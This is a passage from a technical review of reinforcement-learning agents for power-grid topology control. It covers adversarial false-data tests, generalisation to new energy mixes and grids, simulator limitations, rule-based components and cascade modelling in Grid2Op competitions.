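An agent relies on sensor readings and on software that uses them to estimate the state of the grid. Faults or an intruder can corrupt this data. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021) made small changes to the input data of topology agents on a 14-bus and a 118-bus system, designed to make the agents perform as badly as possible. Performance fell significantly, especially when one of the indices they had developed to measure vulnerability was abnormal. Such an index could in principle warn an operator when not to trust the agent.

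A second test, in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* by Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), assumed an attacker with less knowledge of the agent, who could observe the grid data and query the agent but not see its weights. When the attacker changed the data by at most 5%, mean survival in an L2RPN environment fell from 17.9 steps to 4.9. This result reveals little because the agent was weak, lasting only about 90 minutes even with correct data. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 495 steps under random noise, which is impossible for 200 runs with a mean of 14.4.

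A more informative test came from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for operating critical networks. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure this. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposed measures and tried them on a published topology agent for the 14-substation grid, averaging the results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days.

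The false data came from three sources. The first imitated ordinary faults, such as missing or inaccurate readings that last half an hour on average. At the highest setting, a new error began at every step, so around six readings would be wrong at any time. The second changed the data by at most 10% at every step, aiming to make the agent's preferred action look worse. The third was a learned policy that chose when and how to interfere.

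| Source of false data | Survival, relative to correct data | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Above 90%, except at the highest setting | 6 to 34 |
| Small deliberate changes at every step | Above 90% | 2 |
| Learned policy | Below 30% | 53 |

The agent handled random faults fairly well, though it took more actions to earn the same reward. Small deliberate changes rarely altered its decisions, and when they did, the new action often resembled the original. The learned attack policy changed only about one decision in 19 but cut the agent's survival time by more than 70%.

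Well-chosen timing is one likely reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the learned policy could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, while the small deliberate changes had to stay within 10%. Tjhay and colleagues intended both deliberate attacks to go unnoticed by human experts. A zero reading on a heavily loaded line seems fairly easy to detect, though, so a simple plausibility check on readings before they reach the agent, which they did not test, might remove part of the effect.

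The agent could sometimes recover. In one episode under the learned policy, false data led it to a very different grid state, and it returned to the undisturbed state within about 20 steps. After a smaller disturbance later in the same episode, it needed about 200. A brief error in the data can therefore leave the grid in an unusual topology for many hours, during which a line could fail.

These failures may also have something in common with failures after unseen outages. When a line is out, the plain network tested by de Jong and colleagues receives zeros for the line's two ends, so a false zero resembles part of an outage. An agent that responds badly to zeros in unfamiliar positions could have trouble with both. But a real outage also shifts power to other lines and changes their readings, whereas a false zero leaves the other readings unchanged, so the two need to be tested separately.

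### Learned dispatch and a controller for comparison

Chen and colleagues also attacked learned agents that set the output of generators and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits. As a reference, they included a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises its settings using a simplified model of the grid and also received corrupted data. The tests with line attacks had no reference of this kind.

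The table gives average rewards over 200 test samples on a 39-bus grid, and values closer to zero are better. The changes to the data were again at most 5%. A2C, like PPO, is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Controller | Correct data | Random noise | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive | -1.41 | -1.55 | -2.44 |
| A2C agent | -1.42 | -2.22 | -8.21 |
| PPO agent | -2.91 | -1.72 | -15.44 |

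With correct data, the A2C agent matched the model-predictive controller. When attacks made chosen changes to the data, the A2C agent lost 6.8 points and the PPO agent lost 12.5, while the model-predictive controller lost only one point. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for the PPO agent under attack, but the pattern was the same on a six-bus grid. The scenarios were evidently manageable with slightly wrong data, so the weakness was in the learned policies.

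In another test on the six-bus grid, Chen and colleagues chose false data to push the flow on a particular line towards its limit. The PPO agent charged a battery during peak demand, and the line was overloaded for more than eight of the 24 hours tested. An operator could not have predicted this from the agent's average performance on correct data alone.

This is good evidence that the agent is vulnerable, but it does not show brittleness in the strict sense, because the study includes no agent trained on corrupted data. Such an agent might do much better, or it might remain sensitive to changes designed to defeat it. The model-predictive controller also had an advantage that training alone would not give an agent, because it uses a physical model of the grid.

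Wan et al. (2022) found similar weaknesses in emergency control. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, they report that attacks on the observations of one learned controller transfer to others. False data leaves the grid intact, so weak lines are a less plausible explanation for transfer here than in Pan et al.'s experiments. The controllers may have learned similar decision rules. Wan et al. also propose a defence that corrects observations based on the distance between successive states, which relies on real grid data usually changing gradually. A sudden line outage also causes a jump, so such a filter would need testing on real outages before an operator used it with a topology agent.

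Ordinary measurement error is a much smaller problem than error chosen to defeat the agent, according to a test on a local grid in northern Germany. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reduce solar output, car charging and heat-pump use when the grid exceeds its limits. The agent could observe and control only 10% of the connection points. A separate classifier first decided whether there was a violation to correct.

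The agent had trained only on exact measurements. It reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% when tested on exact measurements, and by 98.8% when tested with noise based on the manufacturer's stated accuracy. With noise, the share of violations that the classifier missed rose from 0.3% to 1.2%. The noise was random and independent of the agent's weaknesses, as in the mildest tests by Tjhay and colleagues, where a topology agent also coped well. Neither result is a reason to expect these agents to withstand errors chosen to mislead them.

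## Changes in generation, demand and the grid model

The grid an agent operates can differ from the one in its training data. Its injections (the power that generators put in and consumers take out) may follow new patterns. Its equipment changes when the operator builds a line, retires a plant or installs a battery. An agent that moved from a simulator to a real grid would also face differences because every simulator simplifies the equipment and the operator's work. A line can fail under any of these conditions, so even an outage the agent has practised may occur in unfamiliar conditions.

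### The adaptability track of NeurIPS 2020

The adaptability track tested agents on the 118-substation grid with generation mixes absent from their training data. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) gives the mixes as multiples of the lowest renewable share, 10%. The training shares were therefore 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the test shares were 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. Only the highest test share was outside the training range, by 2 percentage points.

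| Renewable share in the test | Closest training shares | Weeks no agent completed | Of these, judged infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15% and 20% | 0 | – |
| 22% | 20% and 25% | 0 | – |
| 27% | 25% and 30% | 2 | 2 |
| 32% | 30% | 5 | 1 |

Marot and colleagues report that every agent failed in seven of the 24 test weeks, all at shares of 27% or 32%. They name the three weeks they judged infeasible from the start and then discuss only weeks at 32%, so the other four were probably all at 32%.

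If so, some agent completed every feasible week within the training range, and all four failures on feasible weeks were at the 32% mix, just outside it. That looks like a failure to extrapolate. Each test share was two percentage points above a training share, so the 32% mix was no further from the nearest training data than the others, but it was the only one with no training mix above it.

But a higher renewable share also makes the task harder. The feasible failures at 32% all involved a bottleneck at substation 61, where the lines had difficulty carrying away the renewable output. In some of those weeks, lines in the south of the grid overloaded at the same time.

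In the earlier example of three lines between substations A and B, a small increase in generation can turn an unfamiliar case into an impossible one. Suppose an agent trained with 180 MW flowing from A to B has learned to split substation A when line 3 fails. At 190 MW, the split puts 95 MW on each remaining line and still works. At 210 MW, each line would carry 105 MW, and no topology action could save the grid, however well the agent had trained.

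The organisers could have separated the two effects by adding test weeks at 30%, a familiar share that is nearly as demanding as 32%. Frequent failures at 30% would have pointed to difficulty as the cause. Training a second agent at 32% would have been a more direct test. Marot and colleagues report neither comparison.

The leaderboard is weak evidence that changing the mix reduced the learned agents' advantage. An expert system came second with 49.32 points, less than two points behind Baidu's learned agent. In the robustness track, where the opponent was the same in training and testing, a similar expert system finished almost 18 points behind Baidu. The larger grid may also explain the smaller gap, since training on it takes more computing power, and some teams spent only two or three weeks on this track after about two months on the other. Either way, the small gap does not fit well with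 Marot's conclusion that machine learning generalised better than expert systems in these competitions.

The test mixes were also less of a surprise to the teams than the rules suggest. The validation and test weeks came from the same distribution, so the validation set probably contained the same four mixes, and teams could tune their agents on it.

Counting a week as finished if at least one agent completed it is also generous. An agent that completed all 17 finished weeks and did only as well as doing nothing in the other seven would have scored 56.7. Baidu's agent won with 51.06, so it must have failed in some weeks that a rival completed, or done worse than doing nothing in others.

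### The energy mix of the 2022 competition

The 2022 competition moved much further from past conditions. Serré and colleagues based it on RTE's scenarios for a carbon-neutral France in 2050. They produced the time series with ChroniX2Grid, an RTE program that uses data on the grid, weather, demand and power plants to calculate what each plant produces and each load consumes at every step. They set it to favour renewable plants and penalise fossil ones, and allowed it to curtail surplus wind and solar output.

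Although the task was harder than in 2020, participants trained their agents on this same mix and could generate more scenarios to the same specification. The organisers also chose the test weeks by the same criteria as the sample weeks in the starting kit.

The results show what agents can do on a low-carbon grid after training on it. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* reports that topology optimisation reduced the average amount of redispatching by 60% in the winning team's own evaluation. When the organisers repeated the task in 2023, the top two teams both built on the same published agent, according to van der Sar and colleagues. These results do not show how an agent trained on an older generation mix would have performed on the new one.

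Such a test would have been awkward to run because batteries had also been added to the grid. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, lists 99 loads for a version of the 118-substation grid without batteries and 91 for one with them. A plain neural network that expects a fixed list of measurements must be altered before it can take in data from the other version. If it was trained without batteries, it also has no output for charging one.

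### New lines, new grids and retraining

When the operator permanently removes a line, the effect on an agent is like that of an outage that never ends. Adding a line is a different problem, because a plain neural network has no input for the new line's flow and the agent has no action for switching it. A graph network can process a grid with an extra line, but the agent still needs suitable actions to choose from.

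Most agents pick from a list of actions compiled for one grid. The team that won at TU Delft in 2023 compiled its list by running separate searches for the best action after an overload, the best action after an attack on a line, and actions that would limit the damage from a possible attack. Dogoulis and Cordy used such a specialised agent as their strongest comparison on the 118-substation grid, but not on the two smaller grids, where it would have needed a new list that took a huge amount of computing to compile.

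Dogoulis and Cordy say that their method generalises across grids. But they apparently trained a separate agent for each of their three grids, so the claim applies to the training method. It does not mean that an agent trained on one grid could run another.

Much of what an agent learns is specific to particular parts of the grid. Van der Sar and colleagues describe one agent for the 14-substation grid that needed only a few topologies, which it reached by acting at substations 1, 3 and 8. In the 2020 robustness track, the top three agents each acted at 16 to 20 of the 36 substations, and all of them often acted at three hubs. A new line beside one of those hubs could change which action works there.

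Retraining the policy may be the quicker part of adapting to a change. Baidu trained a top agent in 30 minutes on 500 processor cores, according to Marot and colleagues, while Marchesini and colleagues ran simulations for 72 hours on a computer cluster to rank the actions for their benchmark. Grid operators know about a new line long before it enters service, so they have time for both steps, but they don't have time for either when a storm brings down several lines.

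Research on learned power-flow models gives a clearer measure of how much accuracy is lost when a model moves to a different grid. These models predict voltages and flows but do not choose actions, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) trained three graph networks on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid. It also trained the same networks directly on the 500-bus grid, providing a matched comparison that the adaptability track lacked.

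Their error measure uses the fact that all the power entering a bus must also leave it. For each bus $i$ in the set of buses $B$, they calculate the mismatch $\Delta S_i$ between the net power that plants and loads inject and the power that the predicted voltages would send into the lines. The average is

$$L=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}|\Delta S_i|,$$

which is zero for a perfect prediction. Training a network to minimise this mismatch, instead of copying a conventional solver's answers, improved its predictions for the new grid in two of the three designs.

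Training on all three smaller grids together worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, and neither matched training on the 500-bus grid itself. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training helped more than combining the smaller grids, reducing one network's error on the new grid by 54.6%.

Random outages were less useful. The training examples already had up to two components out of service, and Sanghi and colleagues removed two more lines or generators at random. This improved one network but could make the other two worse, perhaps because some of the resulting grids could not have worked at all. Removing lines at random may therefore be an unreliable way to prepare an agent for a new grid, although an agent might respond differently from a power-flow model. Within a single grid, training on single outages did improve predictions for double ones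 in an earlier benchmark that Sanghi and colleagues cite.

### Between the simulator and a real grid

In the competitions, the same kind of program generated the training and test data, so a test cannot reveal an agent's reliance on patterns specific to that program. If simulated wind changed more smoothly than real wind, for example, an agent could rely on that smoothness without lowering its test score. Marchesini and colleagues call the data realistic but synthetic. They want future environments to include real data, or more realistic synthetic data, released in a way that respects privacy. Their team includes staff from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO, so the shortcomings they list reflect operators' experience.

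Survival rates also depend on the line capacities the organisers chose. According to Marot, they set these so that congestion would appear a few per cent of the time. A real grid may be congested more or less often, so an agent's survival rate in Grid2Op is not an estimate of how often it would succeed on a real grid.

Every Grid2Op competition has limited substations to two busbars, although real substations can have more and Grid2Op has allowed more since version 1.9.9. The simulator is too permissive in letting an agent connect any component to either busbar. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators cannot connect every component to every busbar, and that each substation has a limit on how many components it can connect.

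These rules greatly affect the number of possible remedies. Seven components at a substation can be divided between two interchangeable busbars in 64 ways, including unusable ones, and among three in 365 ways. With two busbars, if the wiring ties four of the components to a particular busbar, only eight arrangements remain. An agent whose usual remedy is not among the eight has to find another, much as it would after an unfamiliar outage.

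Operators may also be unwilling to switch equipment as often as the simulator allows. Marchesini and colleagues note an ongoing debate about how often equipment can switch without degrading. In 2020, Baidu's agent survived one attack by taking 20 actions in four hours, which an operator worried about wear might not have allowed.

Agents in Grid2Op also see the complete and exact state of the grid, which a control room cannot. Noise tests by Tjhay and colleagues and by Hoppe and colleagues suggest that ordinary measurement errors do limited damage, but only one of the tested agents controlled topology, and it ran the 14-substation grid.

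Marchesini and colleagues list several further differences.

| Feature | In Grid2Op | In real operation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 118 substations in the competitions | Hundreds to thousands of buses |
| Line failures | An opponent attacks some lines at random | The grid must withstand the loss of any single component |
| Overloads | A line disconnects after a few steps | Operators try to prevent overheating at all costs |
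| Topology and redispatching | An agent may combine them | Some operators plan them together, others separately |
| Maintenance | The line is out until the work ends | Some work needs staff on site, some is remote |

They also ask for more accurate models of batteries, including how much control the operator has over them, and of phase-shifting transformers, which adjust how power divides among parallel paths.

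It is hard to say whether these simplifications make agents look better or worse than they would be in practice. Extra busbars would give an agent more remedies, and fixed wiring would remove some. A larger grid has more paths for power, but also more actions to search and more lines that can fail. An agent trained under one set of rules could do badly even under easier ones, because it would not have practised the remedies they allow.

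A grid operator could measure some of the effect by running the agent on recorded weeks of demand and generation from a real grid, first with Grid2Op's switching rules and then with the substations' real limits. Comparing the first run with the agent's results on synthetic weeks would roughly show how much unfamiliar injections reduce its performance, provided that a search-based controller ran the same weeks to show how hard they were. The second run would show the further effect of the real switching limits. The competition results do not include this comparison, and AI4REALNET (2026) still lists Grid2Op as the environment for its own reinforcement-learning agents.

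Marot wrote in 2022 that such agents were still far from near-perfect even in the competitions, where there is no gap between simulation and reality, and that RTE would not deploy them autonomously.

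## What the agent's rules and simulation checks contribute

A competition agent's trained policy makes only part of each decision, and unfamiliar outages affect some parts of the agent more than others. The policy may respond badly to a failure it wasn't trained on, while a rule that reconnects lines works the same way whichever line failed.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the opponent disconnects a line on the 36-substation grid. A typical agent from the 2020 competition or later goes through these steps.

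1. It compares the highest line loading with a threshold, often 95%. Below the threshold, it does not consult the policy.
2. It reconnects any line that the rules allow it to reconnect. The attacked line stays out for four hours, so it has to wait.
3. If a line is above the threshold, the policy ranks a list of actions, usually a few hundred to 2,000 of them.
4. The agent simulates the highest-ranked actions and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum loading at the next step.
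5. It carries out that action and starts again five minutes later.
6. Once the loadings have fallen far enough, it returns the substations to their original layout, one at a time.

Van der Sar and colleagues list agents whose thresholds for acting range from 60% to 100%, averaging about 93%, and whose thresholds for restoring the layout range from 80% to 95%. One agent restores the layout only between three and six in the morning, when the grid tends to be more stable. The 2021 winner has extra fallbacks for when no single topology action clears the overload. It tries a sequence of topology actions, then redispatching, and finally disconnecting lines.

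### The shortened action list

With two busbars, a substation with $n$ components, of which $m$ are plants, loads or batteries, has

$$2^{n-1}-(2^m-1)$$

usable layouts. The first term counts the ways to divide the components between two interchangeable busbars. The bracket removes the layouts that leave plants or loads on a busbar with no line. A substation with four lines, two plants and one load therefore has 64 − 7 = 57 usable layouts. The number roughly doubles with each extra component, and Marchesini and colleagues note that a single substation on the larger grids can have more than 65,000. The whole 36-substation grid has 66,810 substation actions, so nearly all of them are at one substation.

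Most teams keep only a small part of this. The table uses figures from van der Sar and colleagues and counts only actions that change a substation's layout.

| Agent | Substations in grid | Actions on the list | Share of all such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Jong and colleagues | 14 | 112 | 75% |
| KAIST (WCCI 2020 winner) | 36 | 66,674 | 99.8% |
| Baidu (NeurIPS 2020 winner) | 36 | 732 | 1% |
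| Huawei (NeurIPS 2020, second) | 36 | 208 | 0.3% |
| AlphaZero agent (2022 winner) | 118 | 2,000 | 2.7% |
| TU Delft 2023 winner | 118 | 1,516 | 2.1% |

Huawei's team compiled its list by searching all the actions in many scenarios, including some with attacks, and keeping the actions that the search chose. A later group extended this list to 508 actions by adding those that would keep loadings lowest if one more line, from a set chosen in advance, failed. Together with some other improvements, this raised the score from 46.89 to 49.12.

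A list compiled this way reflects the outages that its developers simulated. Baidu's agent has one list of 500 actions for general use and another of 232 that it uses only when particular lines are out. This suits a competition in which the opponent attacks ten known lines. If a different line failed, the agent would presumably have only the general list, which might not include the best remedy.

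The held-out test by de Jong and colleagues barely measures this problem, because their networks could choose from three-quarters of all substation actions. An agent on a larger grid that can choose from only 1% to 3% of the actions could lose more performance after an unseen outage than their results suggest.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested how the length of the action list affects survival on the 14-substation grid. They compared a greedy agent, which simulates every action on the list, with agents trained by PPO. The table gives the share of steps survived in month-long scenarios. Only the PPO agents tested under attack had trained with an opponent.

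| Actions on the list | Greedy, no attacks | PPO, no attacks | Greedy, attacks | PPO, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 86% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 100% | 87% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 78% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 52% | 56% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

Without attacks, the nine-action list cut the greedy agent's survival by almost half. Under attack, it did slightly better than the longer lists, probably because it excludes layouts in which a busbar depends on a single line. But every agent failed early under attack, so the differences amount to less than half a day. The PPO results also depend on training settings, and the 73-action list did better with others than it does here.

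### What the rules add

The clearest evidence on the rules comes from RL2Grid, a benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, who trained the same algorithms with and without two rules. The idle rule leaves the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its limit. The restoring rule uses those periods to return the grid to its original layout, starting with the substation that differs most from it. The table gives survival rates for PPO, where 1 means surviving a full month. Its topology agents chose from 50 actions.

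| Grid | Topology, no rules | Topology, idle rule | Topology, restoring rule | Redispatching, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118, with opponent | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised survival from 0.74 to 0.99. Survival rose more for deep Q-learning, from 0.07 to 0.86. Without the rule, a policy has to learn that most steps require no action, and until it does, its own switching can cause a blackout.

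The rules also help on the larger grids, but survival there is still far too low. With an opponent on the 36-substation grid, the better rule raised PPO's survival from 0.06 to 0.29, or about eight days. No redispatching agent scored above 0.25 on any grid, and the two algorithms other than PPO that Marchesini and colleagues tried for redispatching stayed at or below 0.08. Without rules, PPO did better with redispatching than with topology actions on all three larger grids. The benchmark has no results for redispatching with an idle rule, so the missing rule may partly explain the poor redispatching scores.

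Marchesini and colleagues stopped every training run after 48 hours. The agents with rules completed far fewer training steps in that time, because working out how to restore the layout takes extra computation. The method can therefore achieve at least the survival rates they reached, although more time might not raise those rates by much. When van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO against an opponent for five times as long, its performance levelled off after the first fifth of the training. The RL2Grid rates describe performance at the end of training, and the paper mentions no separate test scenarios, so the rates are weak evidence of how the agents would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

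The evidence on restoring the layout is mixed. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that staying idle works better than restoring, which is true of their 14-substation grid, but on the three larger grids PPO did better when it also restored the layout. This is possibly because the agent can leave more substations in unusual positions on a larger grid, so the policy has to handle the next overload from a layout that was rare in training. On the 14-substation grid, Zetto and colleagues found that training was most stable when the agent restored the layout only below 85% loading.

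A small change to a rule can matter more than the quality of the policy. Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO policies to act only above 95% loading, then tested them at other thresholds, without line attacks.

| Threshold in training | Threshold in the test | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 80% | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 45% |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the share of steps the same policies survived by 68 percentage points. Policies trained at 80% survived 45% of steps at that threshold, so unfamiliarity with less heavily loaded grids accounts for roughly 26 points of the drop. The other 42 points remain even after training at 80%, probably because the agent intervenes more often than it should. The split is approximate, since policies trained at 80% learned from different situations. Even so, an operator who lowers the threshold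 to be cautious could make the agent perform much worse.

### Simulation and search

All of the top ten teams in both NeurIPS 2020 tracks simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues infer that the teams with learned agents did not fully trust their policies. Some strong agents did not use simulation, including KAIST's WCCI 2020 winner according to the survey's overview, but they are exceptions.

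Huawei's team reported scores for successive versions of its agent, which give an idea of how much learning added. A search over the agent's short action list scored between 40 and 45. A network trained to imitate that search scored about 40, and reinforcement learning raised the score to nearly 50. On the final leaderboard the agent scored 46.89, about two to seven points above the original search. In the adaptability track, the expert system that simulated 200 actions came within two points of Baidu without any learning. In the 2021 competition, the runner-up simulated every action on Huawei's list and chose the one with the lowest maximum loading. Its only neural network helped decide when to raise an alarm.

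In the survey's tests on the 14-substation grid, the greedy agent, which relies on simulation, outlasted the PPO agents with the same 133 actions, both with and without attacks. Under attack, both kinds of agent lasted longer than the do-nothing agent, which lasted 1.9% of the month, but neither came close to completing the month.

The policy's main advantage is speed. The greedy agent took about 370 milliseconds per decision, and the PPO agent took about two milliseconds. Even if each simulation took no longer than on the small grid, the greedy agent would need about three minutes to simulate all 66,810 substation actions on the 36-substation grid. To stay within the competition's 30-minute limit, an agent therefore needed either a short list of actions or a policy to select which ones to simulate.

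A policy can also learn to plan ahead. A greedy agent rejects an action that makes the next step slightly worse, even if it sets up a much better one afterwards. Marot and colleagues believe that planning sequences, together with finding a good list of actions, made the biggest difference between teams. But in more than 70% of cases, each of the top three agents changed one substation and then paused. Over a fifth of the sequences by Baidu's agent had two or three changes, and State Grid's agent sometimes made as many as 15 in a row.

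Another way to plan ahead is tree search, which simulates an action, then further actions from the resulting grid, exploring promising branches the most. The 2022 competition winner used a tree search adapted from AlphaZero over 2,000 topology actions. If topology actions alone did not clear an overload, the agent tried redispatching. If that also failed, it combined redispatching with its five best topology proposals.

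Zetto and colleagues (2026) studied a similar agent on the 14-substation grid. When a line exceeds 98% of its limit, their program runs up to 250 simulations. From a grid state $s$, it next explores the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward after trying the action, $P$ is the probability the policy assigns to it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. For example, suppose $c=1$ and the search has tried one action eight times and another once. If the first has an average reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.5, its total is about 1.07. If the second has an average reward of 0.7 and a probability of 0.3, its total is 1.15, so the search tries the second again despite its lower average reward.

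The strongest PPO agent survived 91.80% of steps, compared with 98.43% for the best version, but it needed only about 100,000 training steps instead of 40 million. A reward of 1 for each step survived worked better than rewards that also counted line loadings or energy losses. Cutting the action list from 203 actions to 82 made the results worse, perhaps because extreme congestion sometimes requires an unusual layout.

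Zetto and colleagues also ran the search without guidance from the policy. The agent still reached 7,220 of 8,064 steps at its best, compared with 7,250 for the version with guidance, and it trained faster. They suggest that the "intelligence" of these agents may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy. The experiment supports this only in part, because the network still learned from the actions the search found, even when it didn't influence the search. Every version also reconnected lines and restored the layout by rule. Zetto and colleagues describe no line attacks, so the experiment does not show whether search would compensate for a policy that was not trained on a given outage.

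### Where the simulation check can fail

A simulator calculates power flows from the physics of the grid, so its prediction for an outage does not depend on whether the agent has trained on that outage. This helps to explain why simulation removed most of the failures on held-out outages in the tests by de Jong and colleagues. But the check is still limited by the actions it is given, the period it covers and the accuracy of its model.

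In many agents, the simulator tests only the actions that the policy ranks highest. If the agent simulates the top 20 actions and an unfamiliar outage leads the policy to rank the right one 200th, the simulator never tests it. The agent can then correctly reject all 20 and still leave the overload in place. Simulating every action on the agent's list avoids this problem, but the agent still can't find a remedy that isn't on the list.

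The check also simulates only a short time ahead. Marot and colleagues note that an agent in the competition could not foresee line failures, and that future demand and generation were uncertain. In the earlier example of three lines between substations A and B, a one-step check would rate splitting substation A and redispatching 45 MW as equal, because it leaves out the risk of losing another line.

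Of these limits, errors in the model are the hardest to notice in competition results, because the agent checks its proposals with nearly the same model that Grid2Op uses to calculate the result. The agent's prediction is therefore almost always right unless demand or generation changes or a new outage occurs. A control room's model can also be wrong about the grid itself, such as which lines are in service.

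In a hypothetical case with the same three lines, line 3 is out and the agent has split substation A, so lines 1 and 2 carry 90 MW each. A faulty signal now shows line 3 as back in service. Every line is loaded below the 95% threshold, so the agent considers restoring the original layout and simulates the result.

| Situation | Line 1 (MW) | Line 2 (MW) | Line 3 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 90 | 90 | out |
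| Check's prediction after restoring | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| Actual result after restoring | 120 | 60 | out |

The check predicts that the maximum loading will fall from 90% to 72%, and it approves the action. The loading on line 1 actually rises to 120% of its limit. If the rules bar the agent from changing substation A again for three steps, and line 1 disconnects after two, the agent cannot reverse the action before the line disconnects. Unless it can quickly redispatch at least 30 MW, line 2 has to carry all 180 MW and disconnects as well. The agent has then caused a blackout on a grid that was within its limits, through a decision that did not involve the policy.

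Some agents would not even react to the overload. Baidu's agent, for example, decides whether to act by simulating the next step with no action, rather than by checking the present loading. Given the wrong status for line 3, the simulation would still show a maximum line loading of 72%, so the agent would leave line 1 overloaded.

Comparing the model's predicted flows with the metered flows could catch this error before the agent acts. If line 3 were in service and connected to the same busbar as line 1, the two lines would carry 45 MW each. The meters show 90 MW on line 1 and nothing on line 3, so the model does not match the grid, and the agent should leave the layout alone until an operator has checked the signal. This safeguard fails if the same fault also corrupts the flow readings. Grid2Op gives agents the correct status of every line, so the competitions never tested whether an agent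 could detect such a mismatch.

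## What the test environment leaves out of a cascade

When an agent fails to relieve an overload, the simulator's rules determine what happens next. In Grid2Op these rules cover little besides overloaded lines, and the episode ends as soon as a load or plant loses its connection. A cascade study mostly estimates what happens after that point, namely how far the failure spreads and how much load the grid loses.

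### How one line takes down the next

After Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line, it recalculates the flows on the remaining grid. If another line is now far above its limit, the simulator disconnects that one too and repeats the calculation. RTE's simulator for the 2019 competition, pypownet, works similarly. Grid2Op can store the intermediate states for later study, but the agent acts only once per step, so it can't intervene between these disconnections.

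In the earlier example, three lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 180 MW from substation A to a city at substation B. The table shows what happens if line 3 fails and nobody acts, assuming a line can stay overloaded for two steps but disconnects immediately at twice its limit.

| Time after line 3 fails | Line 1 (MW) | Line 2 (MW) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 120 | 60 | Line 1 overloads |
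| 10 minutes | out | 180 | Line 1 disconnects and line 2 overloads |
| 20 minutes | out | out | Line 2 disconnects and the episode ends |

Line 2 is at 180% of its limit, just below the threshold for immediate disconnection. The agent therefore has another chance to act, but it now has to redispatch at least 80 MW in two steps.

Slightly different settings would remove most of that chance. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) used pypownet with a tolerance of three steps and immediate disconnection at 1.5 times the limit. With those settings, line 1 would stay connected five minutes longer, but line 2 would disconnect at most one step after it.

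Matavalam and colleagues describe a cascade of this kind on the 14-substation grid, with no agent in control. The line between substations 1 and 4 overloaded and disconnected, and a second line disconnected two steps later. One step after that, two more lines disconnected at 312% and 174% of their limits, leaving part of the grid isolated. The first and last disconnections were 15 minutes apart.

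### Equal survival, unequal losses

In the three-line example, the episode ends when line 2 disconnects, so survival time is the same however much of the city then loses power. Suppose the city has its own 80 MW plant. If automatic equipment cuts off 100 MW of demand quickly enough, the plant may keep the rest of the city supplied. If the plant shuts down too, the city loses all 180 MW.

The difference can be much larger on a bigger grid. In this invented comparison, two agents each run a grid with 3,000 MW of demand through the same week.

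| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | 1,500 steps | 1,500 steps |
| Final failure | The last line to a small town | The main route between two regions |
| Load lost | 30 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Time until power returns | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Energy not supplied | 60 MWh | 27,000 MWh |

The two agents survive equally long, but agent Y's blackout is 450 times as large, measured by energy. If agent Y had lasted 100 steps longer before the same collapse, it would have ranked higher.

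Training can also ignore the size of a blackout. Matavalam and colleagues gave their agent a reward of -100 for any blackout. Suppose an agent can either cut off a small town now or keep everyone supplied for another hour before the whole grid collapses. Both incur the same penalty, but the second gives a longer survival time, so training favours it. A human operator would normally cut off the town. Operators rank this remedy last but keep it for such emergencies.

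Grid2Op's documentation now mentions detaching and shedding loads, which suggests that newer versions can continue a simulation after a partial loss of supply. The competition agents had no such option, so their scores do not measure how well they would run a grid after some customers had lost power.

### What cascade models add

Grid2Op calculates a steady state for each five-minute step. Several processes that spread real blackouts happen within seconds or depend on equipment that the simulator leaves out.

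| Process | Role in a cascade | In Grid2Op |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Falls when plants produce too little, and relays then cut off customers or plants | Absent |
| Voltage | Equipment disconnects when it is too high or too low | Calculated, but does not cause disconnections |
| Protection relays | Disconnect equipment that measures abnormal conditions, sometimes wrongly | One overload rule for lines |
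| Generator trips | Remove power and voltage support | End the episode |

If the power-flow program finds no solution, the episode ends, and Matavalam and colleagues interpret this as voltage instability. The program does not show how the voltage collapsed or which customers would have lost power.

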